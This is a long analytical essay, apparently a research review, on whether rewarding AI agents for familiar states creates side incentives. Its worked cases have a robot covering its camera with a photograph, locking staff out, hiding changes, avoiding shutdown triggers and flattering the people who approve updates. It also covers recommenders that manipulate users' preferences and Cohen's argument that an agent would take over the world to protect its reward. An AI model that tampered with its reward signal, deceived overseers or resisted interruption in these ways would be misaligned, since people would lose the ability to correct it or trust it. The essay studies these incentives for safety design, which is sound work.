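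The agents did take distant rewards into account, though. IC2 used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. With that horizon, locking the doors increased the warehouse robot's total reward at almost any weight on familiarity.

The biggest gap in these experiments is the absence of people. Unlike monsters, particles and boxes, people can ask the agent to stop and can have good reasons for moving. Disruption in the games also mostly harmed the agent, so reducing it tended to improve the score. A more informative test would include changes that help someone else, a penalty for preventing them and a task reward that conflicts with familiarity. The experimenters could then vary the weight on familiarity and see when the agent begins to interfere. SafeLife came close to this, although it had no people either.

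Later work, such as the energy controller for offices, has mostly tried to make surprise minimisation more useful. The survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) describes a successor to SMiRL that minimises future entropy to cope better with environments newly generated by a program. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes agents that switch between seeking and avoiding surprise, depending on which gives them more control over the entropy of their environment. In simple test environments, these agents learned to do well without a task reward, whether the task favoured variety or stability. Such an agent might leave a dark room that a SMiRL agent would stay in, but it could still have reason to interfere, because it chooses by how much it can change the entropy around it.

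## Could the agent make things look familiar, or make people more predictable?

The calculations so far applied log p(s) to the actual state of the world. In a real warehouse, a camera takes a picture, a learned model estimates how common such pictures were in the reference data, and a computer records the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. The robot can raise its reward by moving the shelves back, but it could also put a photograph of the old layout in front of the camera, edit the model or overwrite the recorded number. SMiRL agents avoided seeing surprising objects by looking elsewhere, but this kind of tampering goes further because it changes the output of the sensor or the model.

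Suppose the staff have switched to the new layout, ten steps remain, and putting up the photograph costs the robot 0.2 units of task reward. Each view of the old layout is worth 2.197w more than a view of the new one, so the photograph adds 22.0w in total and is worthwhile at any weight above about 0.009. Moving the shelves back was worthwhile only above 0.13, partly because the staff could move them again. With the photograph, it doesn't matter what the staff do. They keep their new layout, but the familiarity score no longer responds to anything that happens in the warehouse, including a fire. (If the robot needs the same camera for its work, covering it will cost more than 0.2.)

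A familiarity score can also miss a change without anyone trying to fool it. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the true side. Later, the agent starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera now swaps left and right. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so a score based on the camera image alone averages −0.611 in both. A score based on the true side and the camera image together would detect the change, because the camera never used to show "left" when the agent was on the right. But the agent would need another way to know which side it was on.

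A running reference gives the agent another way to make things look familiar, because its own actions determine what goes into the record. If the robot keeps showing its camera the same photograph, the photograph soon fills most of the record and counts as familiar, whatever it shows. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a reward-learning process "uninfluenceable" if the agent can't affect it, and concludes that such a process is impossible to manipulate. A fixed reference meets this condition because its data was complete before the agent acted, but the agent can still cover the camera.

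### The signal and what it stands for

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that tampering is a general problem for advanced agents. The paper considers an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. If people send the agent a large reward because they are satisfied with something in the world, it may conclude that its goal is for the reward to be sent, and no observation can prove otherwise.

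On Hear This Idea, Cohen explains this with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The reward equals the number on the box in what he calls the distal model, and the number the camera sees in the proximal model. Both models fit the agent's past equally well until something comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding up a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent does best by controlling what the camera sees.

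The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will test a hypothesis when the answer is valuable enough.
3. It doesn't start with a very strong bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the models costs it little.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some plan would give it secure control of its reward.
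6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions are enough for the agent to experiment with the paper. The last two support the much bigger claim that the agent would take over the world to protect the camera, because people would switch the agent off if they noticed it doing anything less. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Michael Cohen*, Cohen extends the argument to any physical system whose observations an agent treats as informative about its goal, and says that the tampering would probably lead to the extinction of biological life. LawZero's profile, also titled *Michael Cohen*, limits the claim to algorithms that explicitly plan over the long term with a learned model of the world.

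### What carries over to familiarity

The first three assumptions explain how an agent would discover that its reward depends on a signal. An agent that plans with a familiarity formula doesn't have to discover this, because the formula already applies to its observations. An agent that receives only a numerical score would still need to work out where the score comes from. But "pictures like this are common" is hardly more complicated as a hypothesis than "warehouses like this are common", so the third assumption seems likely to hold.

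The fourth assumption is less certain, because a familiarity reward penalises unusual experiments. Suppose putting up the photograph takes one step, and that step has a probability of one in a thousand. It earns the robot 4.6w less than another step of looking at the new layout would. The robot recovers this loss within three steps of looking at the photograph, so the penalty deters only a very short-sighted robot.

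The robot can gain very little from tampering in the old layout, where it already earns −0.105w per step and the maximum is zero. In the new layout, the photograph adds 2.197w per step. The incentive to tamper is therefore strongest in unfamiliar conditions, when designers most need an accurate score.

Whether the fifth assumption holds depends on what the robot can do. A robot with no arm and no access to its own software can't put up a photograph or edit a model, but one with an arm could cover its camera long before it was capable of taking over anything.

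The bigger claim also requires the agent to value continued reward above being switched off. In Cohen's example it does, because the rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the rewards are log-probabilities and shutdown scores zero, even perfect tampering earns only zero, the same as being shut down, so the robot has no reason to resist being switched off. It could have a reason to resist if shutdown were scored differently.

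### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

One objection is that training doesn't necessarily make an agent want reward. The podcast hosts bring up Alex Turner's forum post "Reward is not the optimization target" and compare training to breeding from whichever dog in a litter does a trick best. The dogs never get treats, so they don't learn to want them. Similarly, a robot trained on a familiarity score might learn to steer towards common scenes without considering the camera.

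Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of new video games must observe something, such as the score on the screen, to learn what counts as success in each, and it can then interfere with that observation. He also thinks it would take tremendous evidence to show that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to maximise it. But he accepts that the argument fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than any hypothesis about computers on planet Earth.

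The objection therefore seems strong for SDC and similar methods, whose policies don't use a familiarity score after training. It is weaker for SMiRL, whose policy receives the parameters of its scoring model at every step.

The hosts also ask whether designers could cover the camera during training to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count. Cohen doubts this would be enough. If the operators press a button to cancel those rewards, the agent can still conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button.

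In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter use a principle called current-RF optimisation to address one form of tampering. The agent judges every plan by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by editing its familiarity model. But the current model would still give the photograph a high score.

These arguments concern capable planners, and the experiments covered here provide little direct evidence about them. The closest case is the sprinkler that made every tomato look watered, but the test's designers had put it there, and the robot could learn to use it by trial and error.

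### Learners that change their own data

An agent's observations often include people, and it can make those observations more predictable by changing what people do. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes. For example, a crash predictor causes such a shift when it warns drivers and they brake, and in this case the shift is desirable. Snowy roads would also change the data of a predictor trained in summer, but that shift isn't auto-induced, because the predictor didn't cause the snow.

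Suppose a news site has two equally large groups of users, and it correctly predicts 90% of clicks in one group and 50% in the other. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If the second group leaves, accuracy rises to 90%, even though the site's predictions haven't improved for anyone.

The site might drive those users away without any pressure to do so. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) distinguishes two ways to train a predictor that influences people. A developer can repeatedly retrain it on the data that followed its last version. The paper explains that, under certain regularity conditions, this settles at a stable point, which need not have the smallest error once the predictor's influence on people is counted. So retraining can narrow people's behaviour through feedback alone. The developer can instead search for the predictor with the smallest error after people have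 reacted to it, which favours predictors that make people easier to predict.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) defines auto-induced shift more narrowly than Krueger and colleagues do, as a system altering its data in pursuit of reward. Krueger and colleagues also include shifts caused by feedback alone.

### What revealed the incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether a learner would exploit its influence over its own data. In one, the learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. In the other, it repeatedly predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step.

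Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an expected loss of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number raises its loss to about 1.25 but removes the loss on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25. Ordinary learners, which reduce only their current loss, almost never did this. Many did once the researchers added population-based training, especially with large populations and frequent copying of the best learners.

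In the prisoner's dilemma, 10 of 30 Q-learning runs ended up mostly cooperating when the learner started with an artificial memory of repeated defection and a fixed first state. Without these, the learner always defected.

The researchers then tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, which rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward in one copy, it has moved to another by the time the benefit arrives, so a different learner collects it. This reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners in both tests, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

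### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article by predicting what the user will click, and the user clicks on something. Users then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in its topic always grows.

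The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training. Recommenders became accurate sooner with it, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

Some of this shift came from feedback alone, because the simulated users changed under either training method. The evidence for an incentive is the additional shift under population-based training, which appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, so it seems only fairly good predictors could exploit their influence.

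Context swapping didn't work here. It had no significant effect on the shift when used with population-based training, and it mainly slowed learning when used alone. The researchers think the method is unsuitable because the copies diverge, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next. Real audiences would presumably differ even more.

The recommender had no familiarity reward, but the experiment is still relevant to such rewards because both the recommender's accuracy and a familiarity score improve when people become more uniform.

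### Pricing energy in an office

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* describes a system that rewards familiarity when the state is people's behaviour. Each day, a utility sets electricity prices, and a controller sets its own hourly prices for office workers, who compete to keep their costs low. The controller learns to set prices that reduce what the building pays. The familiarity term in its reward fits a bell curve to a running record of consumption for each hour of the day, and rewards days that resemble the record.

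The authors wanted this term to keep people's energy use steady and to help the controller learn faster.

With a familiarity weight of 0.12, the controller reached its final performance after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 for a controller without the familiarity term. Both ended with the same energy reward. With the term, consumption also varied less from day to day throughout training. A weight of 0.01 made no meaningful difference, while weights of 0.25 or more led to worse results than omitting the term, perhaps because they discouraged exploration.

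However, the office workers were simulated, and the paper only describes a plan for an experiment with real ones. At one step per day, 50,000 steps would take about 137 years. The simulated workers shift their consumption when prices are high, so steadier consumption could be just a result of steadier prices. The study therefore assumes an effect on people's habits rather than showing one.

The controller also found a stable pattern that its designers hadn't asked for. It moved consumption into the hours just before the expensive period, which created large peaks that would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. The authors attribute this to their simulation leaving out a cost. Even without the familiarity term, the controller learned to move consumption out of the expensive hours, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the result.

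### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tests recommenders whose reward is engagement. Its simulated users are designed to choose more consistently when they have certain preferences. A number, β, sets how consistent they are, and it is 1 at one point in the range of preferences and 4 at another. When users choose between an item worth 1 to them and an item worth 0, they pick the better item 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 4. The recommender can therefore get more engagement by leading users towards preferences that make them predictable.

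The users also adapt their preferences to suit the content they expect to see, while trying not to lose too much as judged by their current tastes. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, another maximised long-term engagement, and a third maximised long-term engagement with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The table gives the average total engagement per user, with the same choices scored by three sets of preferences.

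| Preferences used for scoring | Immediate | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender moved users' preferences away from where they started and into one small region. Users were highly engaged, but what they chose was worth almost nothing when judged by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender, which did no long-term planning, shifted preferences in the same direction but much less.

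Carroll and colleagues chose this setting so that the recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they can't guarantee that the results apply to real users. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Studies of real users haven't settled the question. Krueger and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 internet users in the United States, which found that using social media and search engines was associated with more exposure to opposing views but also with greater ideological distance between users. These findings don't show whether the systems made people more predictable, or whether anything in the systems' training favoured doing so.

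### Familiar people

None of these experiments rewarded an agent for familiarity among real people, so we can only predict from the formula what such an agent would do. Suppose an employee arrives at eight o'clock on 40% of days, at nine on 30%, at ten on 20% and at eleven on 10%. With a fixed reference based on those records, the agent's average reward is −1.280 per day. If it gets her to arrive at eight every day, its reward rises to −0.916. With a running reference, the agent gains more from the same change because her new routine fills the record.

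Either reference gives the agent a reason to make her hours more regular, even if she varies them to look after a child. A fixed reference also gives it a reason to keep her old habits in place. Carroll and colleagues warn of a similar problem with one part of their own penalty. A recommender that only kept users close to their initial preferences would try to stop those preferences from changing. An agent that manages the office calendar could influence when she arrives by scheduling more meetings at eight, and the invitations would look familiar.

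## Can the side incentives be removed while keeping the caution?

The warehouse robot either rearranges the shelves itself or locks the staff out, depending on the weight w, and no value of w makes it do neither. A repair should either allow a value of w that avoids both behaviors or remove the need for w.

### Charging the agent only for its own changes

Stepwise inaction baselines, which compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, can also apply to familiarity. Let ℓ(a) be the expected log-probability of the next state if the robot takes action a, and ℓ(∅) the same figure if it does nothing. Designers could then score the action in three ways:

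- The signed difference is w[ℓ(a) − ℓ(∅)].
- The one-sided penalty is −w max(0, ℓ(∅) − ℓ(a)), so only a loss of familiarity counts.
- The two-sided penalty is −w|ℓ(a) − ℓ(∅)|, so losses and gains both count against the robot.

In the old layout with the doors open, the staff have a 20% chance of switching at the next step, so ℓ(∅) is −0.545. Locking the doors raises ℓ(∅) to −0.105.

| Action | Signed | One-sided | Two-sided |
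|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | +0.44w | 0 | −0.44w |
| Switch to the new layout itself | −1.76w | −1.76w | −1.76w |
| Move the shelves back after the staff have switched | +1.76w | 0 | −1.76w |

The signed difference still gives a robot that looks one step ahead an incentive of 0.44w to lock the doors, the same as the plain familiarity reward did. It subtracts the same number from the reward for every available action, so the actions' ranking doesn't change.

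Under the one-sided penalty, doing nothing scores zero and no action scores more. A robot without a task therefore can't gain by departing from the default, so it passes the formal test for interference. If the task gave the robot 1 unit of reward for switching the layout, any penalty weight above 0.57 would deter it from switching, and it would still have no reason to lock the doors. Krakovna and colleagues' own fix counts only future tasks that would have been possible by default. They show that in deterministic environments this creates the same incentives as a one-sided penalty on lost reachability.

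The calculation must average over chance events before it compares the two options. If it instead compared what actually happened with the average outcome of doing nothing, the robot would be penalized for something it didn't do. When the staff switch, the state scores −2.303 against an average of −0.545, so the penalty is 1.76w. This happens 20% of the time, so the robot would again have an incentive to lock the doors, which would reduce its average penalty by 0.35w.

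The one-sided penalty also removes some useful caution. If wind knocks the robot over, standing up again earns it no reward, even though state correction was originally meant to return the robot to familiar states after a push. Designers could keep the signed reward for the robot's own posture and use the one-sided penalty for everything else, but they would have to decide what counts as part of the robot.

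A one-sided penalty, which counts only losses of ability, also doesn't deter interference that benefits the agent for other reasons. In the experiment by Turner and colleagues, agents with this kind of penalty disabled their off-switch. A two-sided penalty, which counts gains as well, would make the robot reluctant to lock the doors, but it would make the robot equally reluctant to drain a flooded ward.

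The robot can also still gain by hiding its own changes. If it puts a photograph of the old layout in front of its camera and then moves the shelves, the camera shows the same picture as it would have by default. The robot gets 1 unit of reward for the new layout and loses 0.2 for placing the photograph, which leaves 0.8. Moving the shelves openly would give it 1 − 1.76w, so it gets more reward by hiding the change whenever the weight w is above about 0.11.

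### When every action changes everything

Comparisons with inaction work poorly in chaotic environments, where tiny disturbances grow into large differences. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost anything the agent does there leads to a very different state from doing nothing. There may then be no penalty weight that prevents real harm and still lets the agent do its task.

An agent's actions can be typical, such as moving, or atypical, such as firing weapons. If only atypical actions have chaotic effects, a heavy penalty on those effects hardly hinders ordinary work. But if merely moving around has chaotic effects, the penalty prevents the agent from doing its job.

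A familiarity penalty avoids part of this problem because it compares how common two states are, not how different they are. Suppose moving a pallet delays a lorry slightly, which changes the order of that afternoon's deliveries. If the two orders are equally common, the penalty is zero.

However, the problem returns if the robot can predict each afternoon in detail. Suppose the afternoon that follows its action is as likely to be 1 unit more familiar than the default as 1 unit less familiar. The signed differences average zero, but the one-sided penalty averages 0.5w, so the robot is penalized for every movement. Averaging the differences before applying the penalty fixes this, but it also lets an action with a small chance of a very unfamiliar outcome avoid the penalty if it makes other outcomes slightly more familiar.

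Lindner and colleagues expect the incentive to do nothing to grow as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. Coarser descriptions of the world can help, since a robot that doesn't represent individual deliveries can't be penalised for reordering them. But chaotic effects can also affect coarse features, and an advanced system might develop finer descriptions because they improve its predictions.

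### Clinginess before and after an action

A stepwise comparison treats people's reactions differently before and after the robot acts. Suppose the robot can earn 2 units of task reward by installing a label printer. If the staff see the printer, their chance of switching to the new layout at the next step rises from 20% to 50%.

Once the printer is there, the staff's reaction is part of what would happen if the robot did nothing. The robot then has no reason to stop them, so the comparison removes clinginess after the action.

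Before installing the printer, the robot has to count that reaction among the effects of its action, which adds a penalty of 0.3 × 2.197w, or 0.66w. If it locks the doors first, the printer no longer changes what the staff will do. Installing the printer openly earns 2 − 0.66w, while locking the doors and then installing it earns 1, so the robot still locks the doors when the weight w is above about 1.52.

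The one-sided penalty limits this clinginess before an action. The robot gains by bringing the chance of a switch back down to 20% but gains nothing by lowering it further, so it may prefer a milder method that is still a form of concealment, such as installing the printer where few people will notice it.

If designers left people's reactions out of the calculation, the robot could get the staff to move the shelves for it without penalty, as Turner feared when he tried to repair whitelisting. Including those reactions discourages this manipulation, but it also gives the robot a reason to keep people from reacting.

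### Stopping or asking when conditions look strange

An agent can also use unfamiliarity as a signal to stop or hand over control, without being rewarded for staying near familiar states. A participant in the forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* proposes this for a factory robot. In the example, the robot chases a part it has dropped, opens an emergency exit and sees daylight, open sky and buildings. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore familiar images, reconstructs the scene poorly, so a simpler controller takes over and stops the robot.

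Another participant objects that this detector may miss important novelties. Suppose the factory installs a machine with its own AI, and the robot has never worked alongside one. The machine may look enough like older equipment to compress well, even though the robot doesn't know how to behave around it.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove what such a trigger can achieve when the detector works perfectly. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, and it never observes any reward. Apart from some requests at random moments, which train a default learner, each step works as follows:

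1. The default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the states it has stored from earlier requests and finds the most similar one in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is close enough, the agent takes the action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it with the current state.

The main assumption, local generalisation, is that what the mentor would do in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same response. But if the risk rises sharply at 3 mm, the measure of similarity has to treat the two spots as very different.

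*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* had covered only how to avoid disasters. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor would, even when it can't recover from some mistakes. Its average shortfall per step and its rate of requests for help both approach zero as the run gets longer.

That can take a very long time. If n numbers describe the state and the run has T steps, both bounds grow as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), ignoring smaller factors. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 requests when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial dataset could greatly reduce the number of requests. They also acknowledge that nobody has a perfect detector of unfamiliar states.

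### Asking for help too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested imperfect detectors in the video game CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and keep running right. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

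The first five detectors made the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. With each of them, the agent did better over 1,000 test levels than it did without help. But it rarely asked for help when it reached the misplaced coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

The next method was an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual an image looks. It did better when it used the agent's internal representation of the image instead of the raw pixels. Even then, it only matched an agent that asked for help at random moments, and random asking clearly beat the first five methods.

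To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels. The helper given the full image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The helper given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was in view (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. The researchers suggest that the agent never learned to represent the coin, because it could succeed in training without doing so. If so, no detector built on that representation could detect that the coin had moved.

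*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control across 19 simulated environments. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policy.

Language models can use a broader trigger for caution than statistical novelty. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The user's instructions were harmless but left out important details. One prompt told the model to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. The table compares results under this prompt and the standard one for four of the models. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

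| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Just telling the models that they could quit raised safety by 0.17, which the researchers attribute to a "compulsion to act". Helpfulness would probably fall more in ordinary work, because these tasks were designed to tempt the models into risky guesses, and quitting was often the right response.

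### Would the agent avoid interruptions?

A trigger takes familiarity out of the reward, but an agent that plans ahead may still care about the consequences of setting it off. Suppose w is zero, so the warehouse robot gets no familiarity reward, and it earns 0.5 units of task reward per step. A safety system will stop it permanently as soon as the layout changes. If the doors stay open, the robot can expect to lose 6.43 of the next ten steps, or about 3.2 units of reward. Locking the doors reduces its reward by only 1 unit, so the robot locks them.

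This incentive depends on what happens after the trigger. If a mentor takes over and earns 0.4 units per step, the robot loses only 0.64 units by leaving the doors open, so it leaves them open. Handing over to a competent mentor therefore gives the robot less reason to interfere than stopping does. Penalizing the robot for the mentor's time would restore some of that reason. Danesh and colleagues subtract such a penalty from the reward, but in their setting it affects only the decision about who should act, because the agent that needs help has already finished training.

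The agent in the proof by Plaut and colleagues has no such motive. It only checks whether the present state resembles a stored one. It never sees a reward and doesn't plan how to avoid the mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to remove the motive from an agent that does plan. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that rewards could be as low as −L. After a long period of good rewards, it expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A mentor takes over when the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below. If L is 99, a 2% chance of receiving the minimum reward forever is enough to bring in the mentor, because the plan's value is then at most 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−99) = −1.

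The agent plans as if it would never yield to the mentor, so it doesn't count an interruption as a loss. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it with an agent that plans as if its off-switch did nothing. Such an agent wouldn't use resources to protect the switch. But if it learned that its operators would scrap it for ignoring the button, it might play dead when they pressed it, and then seek power to protect itself from being exploited in that state. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because its trigger is internal.

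But an agent that ignores the mentor still assigns low value to unprecedented conditions when it plans. In the example of the colleague who wants to install a new machine in the hospital, suppose L is 99 and the agent sees a 1.5% chance that the machine's arrival will bring the minimum reward forever. Life with the machine is then worth −0.5. If the machine has a 50% chance of arriving and life without it is worth 1, leaving the colleague alone is worth 0.25. If the agent can block the machine by a routine method worth 0.9, it will do so, and the mentor won't step in, because 0.9 is far above −1.

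Protecting against disasters may also require the mentor to step in many times. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to cause an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant. Unlike the bound for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this one doesn't get worse when the environment is complicated. But the bound on how often the mentor has to step in for safety grows in proportion to L. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, that bound is about 690,000 steps if L is 99. For an event of 20 bits, it is about 7 billion steps, even if C is zero.

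The agent can't run in practice, and nobody has tested an approximation. It may also refuse to do helpful new things that its mentors couldn't do. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which its mentors might be unable to stop.

### A shorter horizon

The warehouse robot's incentive to lock the doors comes mostly from its foresight. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method that limits foresight without making the agent useless at long tasks.

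Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if good rewards follow it later. MONA scores each action only on its immediate reward and on an overseer's judgment of how useful the action looks for the future. The robot could still learn to fetch a ladder before it needs one, because an overseer can see why that would help, but it wouldn't learn to lock the doors to get rewards nine steps later unless the overseer approved.

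In one test of MONA, an agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block a camera with a box to collect more reward than its designers intended. The agent trained with MONA did the task as intended. Blocking the camera brought extra reward only several steps later, and MONA should remove plans like this.

MONA does not remove incentives for actions that raise the reward immediately. In the new layout, putting up the photograph immediately raises the familiarity reward by 2.197w, where w is the reward's weight, so a robot that looks only one step ahead would still do it whenever w is above 0.09. At a weight of 1, it would also move the shelves back, which gains 1.76 units and loses 1. The overseer would have to disapprove strongly enough to outweigh these gains.

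The method also relies on the overseer to foresee the consequences of the agent's actions. An overseer who likes an orderly warehouse may approve of locking the staff out, and one who can't follow a good long-term plan may reject it. Developers must keep later rewards from entering training in other ways, such as through population-based training. Context swapping doesn't reliably prevent this.

### Leaving people out of the calculation

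Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed a different approach in 2022, called a path-specific objective. Designers mark part of the world as delicate, meaning that the agent shouldn't use it as a means to an end. The agent then earns reward only for effects that don't pass through that part. During training, designers calculate this reward by simulating the delicate part as if the agent had followed a default policy.

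If an employee's varying arrival times lower the agent's familiarity reward, the agent can gain by filling her calendar with early meetings so that she arrives at a consistent time. If designers mark her arrival time as delicate, the agent's score is always based on her usual habits, so scheduling those meetings gains it nothing.

The designers have to mark whether the warehouse staff move the shelves, not just what the staff want. If they mark only what the staff want, the robot gains nothing by persuading them to keep the old layout, but it can still gain by locking the doors, because a lock doesn't change what they want. If they mark whether the staff move the shelves, the imagined staff move them despite the lock. The robot then loses 14.1w over ten steps whether or not it locks the doors, and it loses 1 more unit if it does.

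This removes the agent's reason to control people but doesn't make it careful with them. If early meetings suit the agent's schedule, it may fill the employee's mornings without regard for her child. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this neutrality, but it means that the reward for familiarity no longer protects the parts of the world that designers marked as delicate.

The method also needs a good causal model and a list of what is delicate. Rewarding familiarity was appealing partly because nobody had to write such a list in advance, although listing the people an agent might influence is presumably easier than listing every possible hazard.

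### Updating what counts as familiar

If the staff decide to keep the new layout, they could add it to the robot's reference data, for example by raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.3. The penalty for each step in the new layout then falls from 2.197w to 0.85w, and the robot benefits from locking the doors for ten steps only at weights above 0.18, instead of 0.07. If the old and new layouts are equally probable, the robot has no reason to lock the doors.

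An update can also go too far. If the staff give the new layout a probability of 0.9 before they have moved the shelves, the old layout becomes the unfamiliar one, which gives the robot a reason to move the shelves before anyone is ready.

Automatic updates don't need approval, but they barely penalise slow changes. Suppose a hospital agent lets its stock fall by 1% a week, and its reference is a bell curve centred on the previous week's level, with a standard deviation of 5% of the original stock. The fall reduces each week's familiarity reward by at most about 0.02w. After 50 weeks, almost 40% of the stock has gone. By then, a fixed reference centred on the original level would reduce each week's reward by about 31w.

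A participant in the forum discussion describes a similar problem with the factory robot. If the robot automatically learns from whatever made it stop, it could step outside, freeze, add the outside world to its training data, and carry on until the next surprise. The participant therefore suggests requiring people to authorise each update.

But then the robot has a reason to influence the people who authorise updates. In the new layout, it earns −2.303w per step before an update and −0.693w after one that makes the layouts equally common. Early approval therefore gains it 1.61w per step, whether or not the new layout is good for anyone. The robot could flatter the person in charge, or hide that the shelves now block a fire exit.

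Designers could make the robot judge its plans by its present reference alone, so that it gains nothing from a future update. But it would then have its old reason to prevent changes to the layout. If it also foresaw that an update would stop its future self from restoring the old layout, it would have a reason to prevent the update too. A path-specific objective could mark the approval process as delicate, so that the robot no longer gains by influencing it, but this again requires a causal model of how people decide.

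It is also unclear whose approval should count, since the manager who approves a layout may not be the person who has to work in it or escape from it in a fire. And although an approved update makes a condition familiar to the robot, people may not have lived safely in that condition for long, which was one of the reasons for valuing familiarity.

### A goal or a warning

One-sided penalties, shorter horizons, path-specific objectives and updated references all keep familiarity in the agent's objective. They block some ways of gaining from it, but a capable agent can still use any that remain, such as the photograph. The one-sided penalty comes closest to solving the warehouse problem because it lets the robot leave both the shelves and the staff alone, provided its sensors are accurate and it correctly predicts what would happen by default.

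Only the trigger uses familiarity as information rather than as something to pursue, and the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues does so completely. But if a robot plans around the trigger and expects to lose reward when it goes off, it again has a reason to seek familiar states. Designers who want only a warning therefore need either a handover that loses the agent little reward or an agent that ignores the handover when planning. They also need a detector that picks up changes such as the coin being moved.
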